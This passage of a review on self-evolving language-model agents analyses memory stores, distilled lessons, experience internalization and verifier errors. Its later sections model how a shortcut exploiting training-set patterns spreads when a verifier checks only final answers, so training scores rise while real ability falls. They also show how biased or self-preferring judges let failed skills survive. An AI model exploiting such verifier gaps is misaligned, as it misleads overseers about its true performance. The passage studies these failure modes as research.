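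The researchers altered whole trajectories by deleting the content under the heading, shuffling the steps or substituting trajectories from unrelated tasks. They altered distilled lessons by deleting them, corrupting some of the words, substituting irrelevant statements (such as a remark that art expresses emotion) or replacing all the text with symbols.

Outside question answering, altering the trajectories usually lowered performance sharply. On ALFWorld, a team of Qwen3-235B agents using G-Memory succeeded on 78.4% of tasks with normal memory, but only 47.8% when Zhao and colleagues gave it irrelevant example trajectories. When they replaced the lessons with symbols instead, the team still succeeded on 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own past trajectories lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

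The trajectories might have overshadowed the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which inserts only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites they tried. However, replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped.

In the ReasoningBank tests, the agent's score mostly did not drop to the level without memory when it was given nonsense. It should have dropped that far if the agent had ignored the nonsense, because the agent would also have lost the benefit of the real lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit comes from the presence or format of the extra text. The word-corruption test is weaker evidence, since most of each lesson remains readable in their example. Success rates can also miss changes in how the agent reached the same result.

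Zhao and colleagues identify three causes, the first being that the lessons are often vague or don't fit the situation. In one shopping task, a user asked how much they would be refunded for a cancelled order. The agent had a stored lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It followed the lesson and reported $2,126.32, the total from the wrong order. Without the lesson, it opened the details and correctly reported $365.42.

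The second cause is how the models process a long prompt. Zhao and colleagues estimated each part's influence on the output using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Distilled lessons had little influence, stored trajectories had moderate influence, and the agent's current attempt dominated. The third cause is that some tasks don't require experience. On questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with intact memory and 63% to 65% under every alteration to it, including alterations to the trajectories.

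These results weaken the argument from inspection. If an agent behaves much the same when symbols replace its lessons, a developer who reads the lessons learns little about what the agent will do. Trajectories affect behaviour more reliably, but they are long and harder for people to check.

Specific lessons can have a large effect, however. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in one of eight attempts to create a private project on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and add two members. Their system then wrote a lesson explaining that a prominent "Invite team members" link leads only to documentation, and how to add people and confirm that they appear in the member list. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all 32 attempts without memory and succeeded in all 32 with the lesson. Song and colleagues picked this example, but the effect is far too large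 to be chance.

### When to consult the memory

Most systems insert memories once at the start or again at every step, whether or not the agent needs them. A later paper, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), introduces ExpWeaver, a method that lets the agent decide when to use them. ExpWeaver adds an instruction that the agent may consult past experience. If the agent writes a special marker while reasoning, the system retrieves memories that fit the current situation, and the agent reads them before acting.

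ExpWeaver beat both fixed schedules in nearly all tests, across four memory systems and seven models. Agents mostly consulted the memory at the first step, and again when a search kept failing. The model's output tended to have high entropy at these moments.

To test whether the content and timing of retrieved lessons mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared ExpWeaver with two altered versions. On ALFWorld with ReasoningBank's lessons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 91.8% of tasks with ExpWeaver, 86.6% when the agent's requests returned nothing, and 84.3% when the system retrieved lessons at random moments at about the same average rate. This suggests that agents use the lessons they ask for.

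Some of these differences must be noise, though. With G-Memory on WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-32B consulted the memory an average of 0.04 times per task, so it read memories in at most 4% of tasks. Yet blanking the memories lowered its score by about 6 points, from 45.6% to 39.5%, which is more than the 4 points those tasks could account for.

Stronger models tended to consult the memory less. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 consultations per task in all three reported environments. If ExpWeaver helped GPT-5.2 in these environments, the benefit came from leaving the lessons out of the prompt, since the model hardly ever read them.

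### Memory on a changing stream of tasks

An agent used for a long time will meet different kinds of tasks, and lessons for one kind may be wrong for another. Chen and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.6 Flash. They gave the agent tasks in blocks of 50, with one kind of task per block, and didn't tell it when the kind changed. After each block, they tested it on separate tasks of every kind, with eight attempts per task.

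ReasoningBank was compared with two methods that edit the agent's instructions. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt that the agent reads on every task. Meta-Harness edits the prompt, memory files and control code, and accepts an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task. The table gives averages over four streams, in percentage points relative to the original agent.

| Method | Gain right after practice | Loss caused by other blocks | Gain at the end |
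|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The loss column combines two effects. Lessons from other tasks can lower performance on a kind of task the agent hasn't practised yet, and the agent can later forget a kind it has practised. GEPA learned the most and lost the most, because every rule it writes affects every task. In one stream, it compressed seven sections on database queries from 3,386 characters to 1,034 when the tasks changed. A 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end of the stream.

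ReasoningBank avoids overwriting, but retrieving lessons by similarity can return the wrong ones. In one stream, the agent first practised on requests with missing information, where it should ask the user a question, and then on complete requests, where an unnecessary question counts against it. ReasoningBank's gain on the incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points after the first block to 4.5 after the second, because 52% of the lessons it retrieved for them now came from the complete requests.

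A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't fix this, because the average similarity between a request and its closest match was about 0.84 whether the match came from the same kind of request or the opposite kind. MemRL's values might not help much either, since each memory's single value averages its results across every task that uses it. The system would need to detect missing information before it chooses a lesson.

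Chen and colleagues tested a version of ReasoningBank that inserts the closest match, however poor it is. When the kinds of task were very different, such as science experiments and database queries, it always retrieved irrelevant lessons until it had stored some from the same kind of task. After that, it didn't retrieve lessons from the wrong kind.

### What happens when the memory only grows

These streams had at most 200 practice tasks. Song and colleagues ran a longer test with GPT-5.6 Sol on 450 software problems. At intervals, they tested the agent on the first 50 problems and on 50 it had never seen. AWM and ReasoningBank helped at first, but the agent eventually did worse with either one than without memory, on both old and new problems. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful older ones and that the agent keeps retrieving faulty lessons.

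Their own system, Hippo, revises its memory as it learns.

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, all with the same memories.
2. A judge flags each attempt that failed or that succeeded through wrong reasoning, and the system writes a reflection on it. If all eight attempts succeeded for the right reasons, the memory stays unchanged.
3. A language model compares the attempts and writes one candidate lesson, including when it applies.
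4. The model compares the candidate with similar stored lessons. It discards duplicates, adds conditions where lessons conflict, and deletes entries that the new lesson replaces.

The table gives the results after 400 tasks.

| Memory | First 50 problems (%) | New problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of AWM and ReasoningBank | 62 | 60 |
| Hippo, adding lessons only | 72 | 66 |
| Hippo | 86 | 82 |

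Hippo then held 83 lessons, compared with 270 for AWM and 665 for ReasoningBank. Revising the memory accounts for 14 points of Hippo's 24-point lead on the first problems and 16 points of its 22-point lead on the new ones. The test used a single sequence of tasks, so it doesn't show how soon other memories would start to do harm.

Revision can also make a memory worse. On WebArena, the agent scored 64.2% without memory and 72.9% with Hippo. When Hippo only added lessons, the score was 70.1%. When it could also freely rewrite and merge existing lessons, the score fell to 54.6%, lower than with no memory at all. GEPA's losses point to the same risk, since repeated rewriting can remove the details that made a lesson useful.

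Song and colleagues argue that a memory system should also have to beat giving the original agent more attempts. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory averaged 64.3% per attempt, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo, which had made eight attempts at each task it learned from, averaged 71.8% per attempt on the same sites. Eight attempts without memory would therefore do slightly better than one attempt with Hippo, if a reliable verifier could pick out the successful attempt. Memory has the advantage when there is no such verifier or the agent can make only one attempt.

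## The case for developing the store and the model together

An agent that only reads stored lessons must retrieve the right ones for every task, and loses their benefit whenever retrieval fails. A model that learns only through training keeps what it learns, but needs many attempts to learn it. When the two are combined, the agent can use new lessons immediately as text, while training gradually teaches the model to apply the useful ones without retrieving them. The improved model then makes better attempts, from which the system can draw better lessons.

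The main reason to develop the store and the model together is that a lesson's value depends on the model reading it. A reminder to check a product's size helps a model that often skips this step, but distracts one that always checks. In *Complementary RL*, Muhtar, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw this effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MiniHack Room, a small dungeon game, with a fixed store of lessons written in advance. The lessons raised success early on, but their benefit shrank as training continued.

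### EvolveR: writing principles and training on their use

In *EvolveR*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an early complete version of this loop for agents that answer questions by searching documents. Before running the loop, they fine-tuned the model on about 700 worked examples from GPT-4o to teach it the format.

1. Attempt. The agent answers a question. It can search the documents and its own store of principles as often as it likes, and each search of the store returns three principles.
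2. Distill. With its weights frozen, the same model reviews each attempt and writes a principle: advice from a success or a warning from a failure.
3. Merge. The system removes duplicates and compares each new principle with the store. If a stored principle has the same meaning, the system files the new attempt under it.
4. Score. The system counts how often the agent uses each principle and how often it then succeeds.
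5. Prune. At intervals, the system deletes principles with low scores.
6. Train. GRPO updates the model on eight attempts per question, including whatever principles the agent retrieved. The loss skips the retrieved text, so the model learns to act on principles rather than recite them.

The score of a principle is

(successes + 1) ÷ (uses + 2)

A new principle therefore starts with a score of 0.5. If its first two uses both fail, its score falls to 0.25, below the usual limit of 0.3, and the system deletes it. After ten uses, it needs at least three successes to survive. Like MemRL's values, this score measures how often the agent succeeds with a principle, not how much the principle helps, so a principle that raised success on very hard questions from 5% to 20% would probably be deleted.

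Wu and colleagues labelled 100 principles by hand. Of the high-scoring ones, 82% were correct and specific enough to act on, compared with 26% of the low-scoring ones. Half of the low-scoring ones were merely vague advice, such as to read the context carefully.

The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Search-R1 is an earlier method that trains an agent to search documents but does not store principles.

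| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, answering directly | 13.4 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 |
| EvolveR, without its store during the test | 34.0 |
| EvolveR, fine-tuned on successful attempts instead of GRPO | 35.7 |
| EvolveR | 38.2 |

With 7 billion parameters, EvolveR scored 41.7% and Search-R1 scored 38.5%. With the smaller model, 1.5 points of EvolveR's 5.7-point lead remained when the agent could not read its principles. Most of the lead therefore depended on the store, although removing the store also disrupts a routine the agent practised throughout training.

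The reward directly encouraged that routine. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the agent earned a small bonus, which was largest when it took six reasoning steps and made six searches covering both documents and principles. By the end of training, it averaged about six reasoning steps, four document searches and two searches of its stored principles. Because the bonus encouraged these searches, the agent's frequent use of its principles is not evidence that they helped.

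Another result casts doubt on how much the content of the principles mattered. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues raised the pruning limit from 0.3 to 0.9. A principle needs eight successes in eight uses to reach 0.9, so this should have deleted nearly everything except recent additions. The agent still scored 27.6%, compared with 27.0% at the usual limit and 12.3% when it could not retrieve anything. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that agents often did about as well with nonsense lessons as with real ones.

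### Whether a model does better with its own principles

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write the principles.

| Size of the agent's model | Own principles (%) | GPT-4o-mini's principles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| 3 billion | 38.2 | 37.0 |

They conclude that once a model can write good principles, its own principles suit it better, which they call "cognitive alignment". The evidence for this is thin, because nearly all of the 1.2-point lead at 3 billion parameters comes from one benchmark, PopQA, where the model scored 7.5 points higher with its own principles. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 37.3% with its own principles and 37.1% without them.

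Muhtar and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their agent's success rose by about 5 points when they replaced the 4-billion-parameter model that wrote its lessons with a 30-billion-parameter one. However, the lesson-writing model also learned during training, so a stronger one could adapt to the agent it was helping.

### Training the writer alongside the actor

EvolveR trains its model only on answering questions, so any improvement in its principles is a side effect. Complementary RL trains two separate models, an actor that performs tasks and a writer that maintains the lessons. The writer reads each finished attempt and adds a lesson, revises the one that guided the attempt, or does nothing. Every few steps, it also merges overlapping lessons.

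A lesson gets a score of +1 when an attempt that used it succeeds and −1 when the attempt fails. The writer trains on each lesson's average score, so it becomes more likely to write the kind of lesson that precedes success.

The actor makes half of its attempts at each task with a lesson and half without. When every attempt had a lesson, the actor stopped improving early, apparently because it came to rely on the lessons. Muhtar and colleagues also compute advantages separately for each half, because a shared baseline made training collapse.

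Suppose three of four attempts succeed with a lesson and one of four succeeds without one. A shared baseline gives every success an advantage of +1. With separate baselines for the two groups, each success with a lesson gets +0.58 and the success without one gets +1.73. The actor therefore learns most from succeeding without a lesson, which it must do for the skill to end up in its weights.

Muhtar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter actor on three environments at once and compared the full method with versions that held one of the models fixed. The table gives success rates in percent.

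| Version | MiniHack Room | WebShop | ALFWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor trained without lessons | 68 | 81 | 72 | 74 |
| Fixed writer, tested with lessons | 41 | 67 | 69 | 59 |
| Fixed writer, tested without lessons | 39 | 59 | 64 | 54 |
| Fixed actor, trained writer | 49 | 37 | 13 | 33 |
| Both trained, tested with lessons | 78 | 87 | 82 | 82 |
| Both trained, tested without lessons | 75 | 84 | 74 | 78 |

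(The paper lists the first average as 75, but the three scores average 74.) An actor with a fixed writer scored 15 points lower than one that received no lessons. Muhtar and colleagues attribute this to misalignment, in which the actor changes while the writer keeps producing lessons for an earlier version of it.

They measured how much success fell, but they didn't measure the misalignment directly. When they trained on MiniHack Room alone, a fixed writer was slightly better than no lessons, so the writer becoming outdated can't be the whole explanation. During the joint training, lessons from one environment also appeared in another, which could account for much of the drop in success. Training may simply have made the writer better at writing lessons for any actor. Pairing a trained writer with an earlier version of the actor would help separate these explanations.

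Researchers also disagree about whether one model can both write skills and use them. Muhtar and colleagues could not keep training stable with shared weights and blamed conflicting objectives. *Evolving-RL* (2026) calls that diagnosis mistaken and trains a single model to do both. *SEED* (2026) likewise analyses attempts with the latest version of the model that makes them. It distinguishes stale experience, which fresh attempts fix, from stale supervision, which remains if an older model interprets those attempts.

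### Training a model to act without the text

In Complementary RL, lessons enter the actor's weights only indirectly, through rewards. Internalization does this directly. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes the basic method. A student model answers without the text, while a teacher, often the same model, reads the text and gives its own probabilities for each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

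sum over possible tokens of: student probability × ln(student probability ÷ teacher probability)

Suppose a lesson makes the teacher open an order's details with probability 0.9 and answer immediately with probability 0.1. Without the lesson, the student gives these actions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the divergence is 1.03. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04.

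A single round of training can transfer much of the benefit of stored experience to a model's weights. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let a model read the record of its earlier attempts at a task and choose a new action at each point in that record. They then trained the model to make those choices without the record. On 749 software tasks, the original model succeeded 5.3% of the time without the record and 76.4% with it in the prompt. After training, the model succeeded 51.4% of the time without the record. Fine-tuning on the recorded actions reached only 8.0%, perhaps because the model also learned the mistakes in them. The records came from these same tasks, so the scores measure retention more than performance on new tasks.

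### Experience Funnel: moving only what the text made possible

In *Experience Funnel* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2026), the system first stores new experience in a text and later moves part of it into the model's weights. It uses a batch of attempts to propose edits to this text, which covers procedures and common mistakes. It accepts the edits only if they improve results on separate validation tasks.

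To decide what to move, the system has the model attempt each training task without the text, with the old text and with the new text.

| Did the old text help? | Did the new text help? | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Newly useful | Full weight |
| Yes | Yes | Persistently useful | Adjustable weight |
| Yes | No | Regressive | None |
| No | No | Inactive | None |

A text helps if the model earns a higher reward with it than without it. This leaves out tasks that the model could already do. In each attempt where the text helped, the system gives more weight to the tokens whose probabilities change most when the model reads the text. If the text affected only one token out of ten, that token would get a weight of 10 and the others 0. Training combines this weighting with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the system keeps the updated model only if it passes a validation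 test without the text.

Gao, Song and colleagues tested this mainly on SearchQA, a question-answering task, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Training raised the model's accuracy without the text from 58.1% to 61.3%, and giving the trained model its latest text raised it to 62.4%. The original model scored 60.2% with the same text, which supports the idea that a text and a model come to suit each other.

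The selection rule is less well supported. After the second update, training on both useful categories gave 63.0%, compared with 58.9% for training on everything. But a task enters those categories whenever the new text helps, regardless of how the old text performed. The old text affects only the weighting, so this result doesn't justify the extra set of attempts made with it. The scores also vary between experiments. In a separate test, training without an evolving text reached 62.8%, higher than the full method's 62.4% in the main results.

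A comparison of teachers raises a bigger problem. The main experiments used a 27-billion-parameter teacher, nearly seven times the size of the student. The student's accuracy was 58.1% before training, and the table gives its accuracy afterward.

| Teacher | Teacher without the text (%) | Teacher with the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| 27 billion parameters | 56.3 | 61.2 |

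The large teacher helped only when it was given the text, so a bigger model's general knowledge alone does not explain the gain. But when the teacher was the same size as the student, adding the text made the student worse. Most of these results come from single runs, and they do not show whether an agent could use this method to internalize its experience without a stronger model.

### ENGRAM: checking before removing the text

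A system can stop retrieving a lesson once it is in the model's weights, but if it stops too soon, the model loses guidance it still needs. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats training on a skill and removing its records from retrieval as separate decisions.

A skill enters training if the model already performs it well enough, or if the store holds at least two successful demonstrations by a stronger teacher. The second route lets the model learn skills it can't yet perform. The system then fine-tunes an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the actions in successful attempts. The training prompts still contain retrieved text, so unlike context distillation, the training itself does not teach the model to work without that text.

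Afterwards, the system tests each skill on reserved cases, comparing the new model without retrieved text to the original model with it. It moves the skill's records from retrieval to an archive only if the new model's score is high enough relative to the original's and also above a fixed minimum.

Yang, Li and colleagues tested the removal rule on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Three of five skills passed.

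| Rule | Records still available | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove after training, without a check | 13 | 66.8 |
| Remove the same number as ENGRAM, at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove after a successful check (ENGRAM) | 269 | 70.9 |

The check clearly chose better than chance. However, 584 of the 600 records came from the benchmark's official training examples, so the test is weak evidence about experience that an agent gathers itself. The checks can also use very few cases. For one record, the new model passed two of five cases after the first update and the original model with text passed four, so the record stayed. After the second update the scores were three and two, and the system removed the record, a decision that one different result could have changed.

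ENGRAM's other experiments give the clearest support for using both routes. The table compares versions built from the same experience, all using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Version | ALFWorld (% success) | WebShop (% success) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights with text | 82.1 | 75.0 | 64.2 |
| Trained weights without text | 85.1 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Trained weights, with text where needed | 90.3 | 83.4 | 71.5 |

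The same order held on all six benchmarks. However, Yang, Li and colleagues point out that deleting a record doesn't erase what the model learned from it, including any errors or private information.

### Capability collapse over repeated rounds

A self-evolving agent would have to internalize new experience repeatedly. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that methods that work well once can make the model worse when repeated. There was already a hint of this in Complementary RL. When Muhtar and colleagues added a step that trained the actor to repeat its successful guided attempts without the lessons, results improved at first but collapsed later in training.

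Chen, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions by researching them on the web. In each of three rounds, the current model attempted questions from a set of 15,000, and a language model, usually DeepSeek-V4, summarized the attempts as lessons. The current model, given these lessons, then served as the teacher for the next model, which had to act without the lessons. The researchers varied three aspects of this process.

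The first was how general the lessons were. Lessons about single instances improved results in the first round, but the model later fell below its starting level. The gains from general principles lasted longer. In a sample, 93.9% of the instance lessons contained details specific to one question. Only 3.7% contained a reusable strategy, compared with 84.0% of the principles. Training on such details teaches the model facts about old questions that can mislead it on new ones.

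The second was whether the teacher saw all the lessons throughout the attempt or a selection chosen for each step. The third was who made the attempts used in training. In the on-policy version, the student acted and the teacher corrected each step. In the off-policy version, the teacher acted and the student learned only from the teacher's successful attempts.

The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites, when the model worked without lessons. Its accuracy started at 16.6%. All versions used general principles.

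| Writer of lessons | When shown | Who acted | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Student | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All at once | Teacher | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Student | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Step by step | Teacher | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| The model itself | All at once | Teacher | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
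| The model itself | Step by step | Teacher | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

Showing lessons step by step made the largest difference. After three rounds, the model answered without searching in 63.8% of cases when all the lessons were shown at once, and in none when they were shown step by step. Chen, Yang and colleagues explain that a lesson about when to stop and answer is useful late in an attempt, but a teacher given it from the start may stop too soon, and the student copies this.

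Their remedy combines general principles, step-by-step lessons and successful attempts by the teacher. They argue that a teacher correcting a student's attempt can only show how to recover from mistakes the student has already made, whereas a full attempt by the teacher shows how to use the lessons from start to finish. After one on-policy update, the student's attempts grew from 2.5 turns to 21.9, while the teacher's took 4.5.

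The remedy prevented a decline but brought little growth after the first round. With DeepSeek-V4's lessons, the model gained 14 points in the first round and 2.5 more over the next two. With its own lessons, it gained 12.4 points and then 1. The evidence for letting the teacher act is also confounded, because only that version discarded failed attempts. A stronger model may have contributed too, since DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher attempts according to the paper's appendix, but the student model with lessons did according to the main text.

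### Why each new teacher gets worse

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, found the same collapse in household tasks and a crafting game. The methods they tested included one from *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly collects experience and internalizes it on-policy, and one from Gou and colleagues, in which the teacher supplies the actions. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, which started at 57.0%.

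| Method | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| Gou and colleagues' method | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Online Experiential Learning with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

Letting the teacher choose the actions is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. The results probably differ because the teacher in Gou and colleagues' method chooses single actions at points in an old attempt, so it still starts from the student's mistakes, whereas the teacher in Chen, Yang and colleagues' remedy makes whole attempts of its own. Making whole attempts requires running the teacher in the environment, which isn't always possible.

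Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to training the model only to act without lessons, which can damage its ability to use them. The model still needs this ability because the student from each round becomes the teacher for the next. When they kept the tasks and lessons fixed, the model's success with the lessons fell from round to round. Chen, Yang and colleagues saw an extreme case. After two rounds with its own lessons shown all at once, their model scored 18.7% without lessons and 9.0% with them. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that giving a model text it has already internalized often makes it fail on problems it can solve without the text.

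ReSAIL adds a penalty that keeps the student's behaviour with lessons close to the teacher's, trains only on the steps where the lessons change the teacher's predictions most, and balances the weight of different attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter model, step selection alone raised first-round success from 47.1% to 61.5%, but success fell to 37.8% by the third round, about the same as without selection. The penalty alone gave 49.0% in the first round and 53.9% in the third. All three parts together gave 57.3% and 67.2%.

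Experience Funnel also concentrates training on the places where the text has the most effect, but it has no penalty to protect the model's use of text. Its validation tests might stop a harmful update, but they run the updated model without the text, so a model could pass them while becoming worse at using the next text it is given.

### Whether the later tests ran long enough

Neither Experience Funnel nor ENGRAM has been shown to avoid collapse. Gao, Song and colleagues ran Experience Funnel for five rounds, but the system rejected the new text in three of them and so updated the weights only twice. ENGRAM's main experiments used a single update, and Yang, Li and colleagues say that longer sequences still need study. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiments, one of the worst collapses came in the third round, when accuracy fell to 12.8% after rising to 31.0% in the second, so a test with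 only two updates would have missed it.

ReSAIL and the remedy from Chen, Yang and colleagues both kept working for three rounds, past the point where the failures they were designed to prevent had appeared. ReSAIL's scores were still rising in the third round, so it may keep working, but three rounds are too few to show whether either method prevents the failures or only delays them. An agent that updated its weights every night would go through more than three rounds in its first week.

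## How early errors and habits are reinforced

A system that learns from its own attempts can strengthen whatever it happened to do first. An early success enters the store, later attempts resemble it, and the successful ones enter the store too. Supporters of reuse expect mistakes to fade instead, because the verifier judges every new attempt. Either can happen, depending on what keeps the error going. There are four main mechanisms:

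- Filter error: the verifier accepts bad attempts and the system learns from them.
- Imitation of retrieved records: the agent copies a stored attempt, mistakes included, and the system may then store the copy.
- Overfitting to early data: heavy training on a few early attempts leaves the network less able to learn from later ones.
- Chance dominance: one of several equally good approaches succeeds first and crowds out the others.

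### When the filter favours a shortcut

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model uses a sound method in 90% of its attempts and a shortcut in 10%. The verifier checks only final answers. It accepts 80% of the sound attempts and 90% of those using the shortcut, which exploits a pattern in the training problems. After each round, the model learns to imitate the accepted attempts, so each approach makes up the same share of the next round's attempts as it did of the accepted ones.

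After one round, the shortcut's share is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.72) = 11.1%. The ratio of the shortcut to the sound method has risen from 1/9 to 1/8, a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. The ratio grows by this factor every round, so after *n* rounds it is 1.125ⁿ ÷ 9. The shortcut overtakes the sound method after 19 rounds, when 1.125ⁿ first exceeds 9 (1.125¹⁸ is 8.3 and 1.125¹⁹ is 9.4).

The last column of the table assumes that the shortcut solves only 40% of new problems, which lack the pattern, while the sound method still solves 80%.

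| Round | Shortcut's share (%) | Training attempts accepted (%) | New problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 81 | 76 |
| 10 | 27 | 83 | 69 |
| 19 | 51 | 85 | 60 |
| 30 | 79 | 88 | 48 |
| 40 | 93 | 89 | 43 |

A developer who watched only the training score would see steady improvement. The same process can remove a bad habit. If the verifier accepted the shortcut 70% of the time, the shortcut's odds would fall by 12.5% each round, and its share would be below 1% after 19 rounds.

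Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" that is a real case of filter error. Their models began to put invalid code blocks in answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers traced the habit to high-entropy attempts in the replay buffer. A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts such an attempt whenever the answer is right.

Replaying early successes can also rescue a weak model. In the ExGRPO experiments, Llama-3.1-8B solved so few problems that on-policy training gave it almost no reward, and its entropy eventually exploded. Replaying its few early successes stabilized training. For this model, replay started without ExGRPO's usual delay.

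An early success may be called a "lucky hit" because it is rare or because its reasoning is wrong, but a rare success may still rest on sound reasoning. A model that almost always fails can tolerate more bad records than a model with plenty of successes to choose from, because without replaying doubtful successes it often has no learning signal.

### How a judge's mistakes accumulate

Many tasks have no answer key, so another language model has to judge the attempts. It can make a false admit, which accepts a failed attempt, or a false reject, which turns down a good one. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports a 10% false-admit rate and a 21% false-reject rate for one such judge. A simpler check, which compared the agent's actions with a reference, had rates of 21% and 12%. The two made similar numbers of mistakes overall, but only false admits let through a change for the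 worse.

These rates are uncertain because the test used only 20 tasks. The judge's four false admits all came from repeated runs of one task, so its actual false-admit rate could be as high as 37%. To show that the rate is at most 5%, a judge would have to reject failed attempts on about 59 separate tasks without a mistake.

The number of bad records that enter the store also depends on the agent. If a share *s* of its attempts are correct, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

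(1 − *s*) × false-admit rate ÷ [(1 − *s*) × false-admit rate + *s* × (1 − false-reject rate)]

The table applies this formula to the two sets of reported rates.

| Agent's true success (%) | Wrong among those the model judge accepts (%) | Wrong among those the action check accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 68 |
| 30 | 23 | 36 |
| 50 | 11 | 19 |
| 80 | 3 | 6 |

With the same judge, more than half of a weak agent's stored records are wrong, compared with 3% of a strong agent's. Early records are therefore the least reliable, and a system that keeps them indefinitely continues to learn from them.

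The calculation assumes that a judge is equally accurate on easy and hard tasks, which is probably too generous. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that without a reference answer, a judge's ability to solve a task limits how well it can evaluate answers. An agent would then judge its own work least reliably on the tasks it fails. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from verbal feedback, similarly reports that self-correction works less well when the critic shares the model's blind spots. Judges can also favour their own output, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* names this self-preference as one way that model judges distort comparisons.

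Self-judgment can still work fairly well. *HyperSkill* (2026) describes a skill memory that labels each skill by whether the attempt behind it succeeded. When GPT-4o judged its own attempts instead of checking them against the correct answers, its success rate fell from 62.0% to 60.0%, from 51.2% to 47.3% and from 44.2% to 38.9% on three benchmarks. The paper describes this as keeping 88% to 97% of the performance, and attributes it to ranking skills across several retrieved groups, which dilutes the occasional wrong label. But these percentages include tasks that the agent could solve without memory. If it could solve 35% of the third benchmark's tasks without memory, for example, self-judgment would have removed more than half of the benefit of memory.

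Errors in judging also affect which skills are deleted. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, propose a minimal set of maintenance rules for skill libraries and analyze why such a library should not diverge. *The Blind Curator* (2026) explains that retiring bad skills keeps a growing library from becoming worse than no library, but that this guarantee assumes an unbiased reward. A biased judge can disable retirement without any visible sign.

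A short calculation shows why there is a threshold. Over many uses, the success rate that the judge records for a skill is

true success × (1 − false-reject rate) + true failure × false-admit rate

Suppose the system deletes a skill when this recorded rate falls below EvolveR's usual limit of 30%. Suppose also that the judge's false-reject rate is 21%.

| False-admit rate (%) | The system deletes skills with true success below |
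|---|---|
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 30 or more | None |

If the judge wrongly passes 30% of failures, even a skill that always fails has a recorded success rate of 30%, so the system keeps it. The error rate at which this happens depends on the success rate below which the system deletes skills, so no single level of judge accuracy is safe for every system.

### Copying what the agent retrieves

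Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how stored mistakes affect later attempts. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, that read complete records of earlier tasks and outputs:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It had 2,392 tasks and read four records for each.
- AgentDriver predicts a path for a self-driving car. It had 2,000 tasks and read one record for each.
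- CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on internet-connected devices from network data. It had 1,200 tasks and read three records for each.

Each agent started with 100 to 180 records. In one condition the memory never changed, and in another the system stored every attempt. In the third, a language model decided what to store, and in the fourth, a strict filter compared each output with the correct answer to simulate a human reviewer. The table gives success rates in percent.

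| What the system stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
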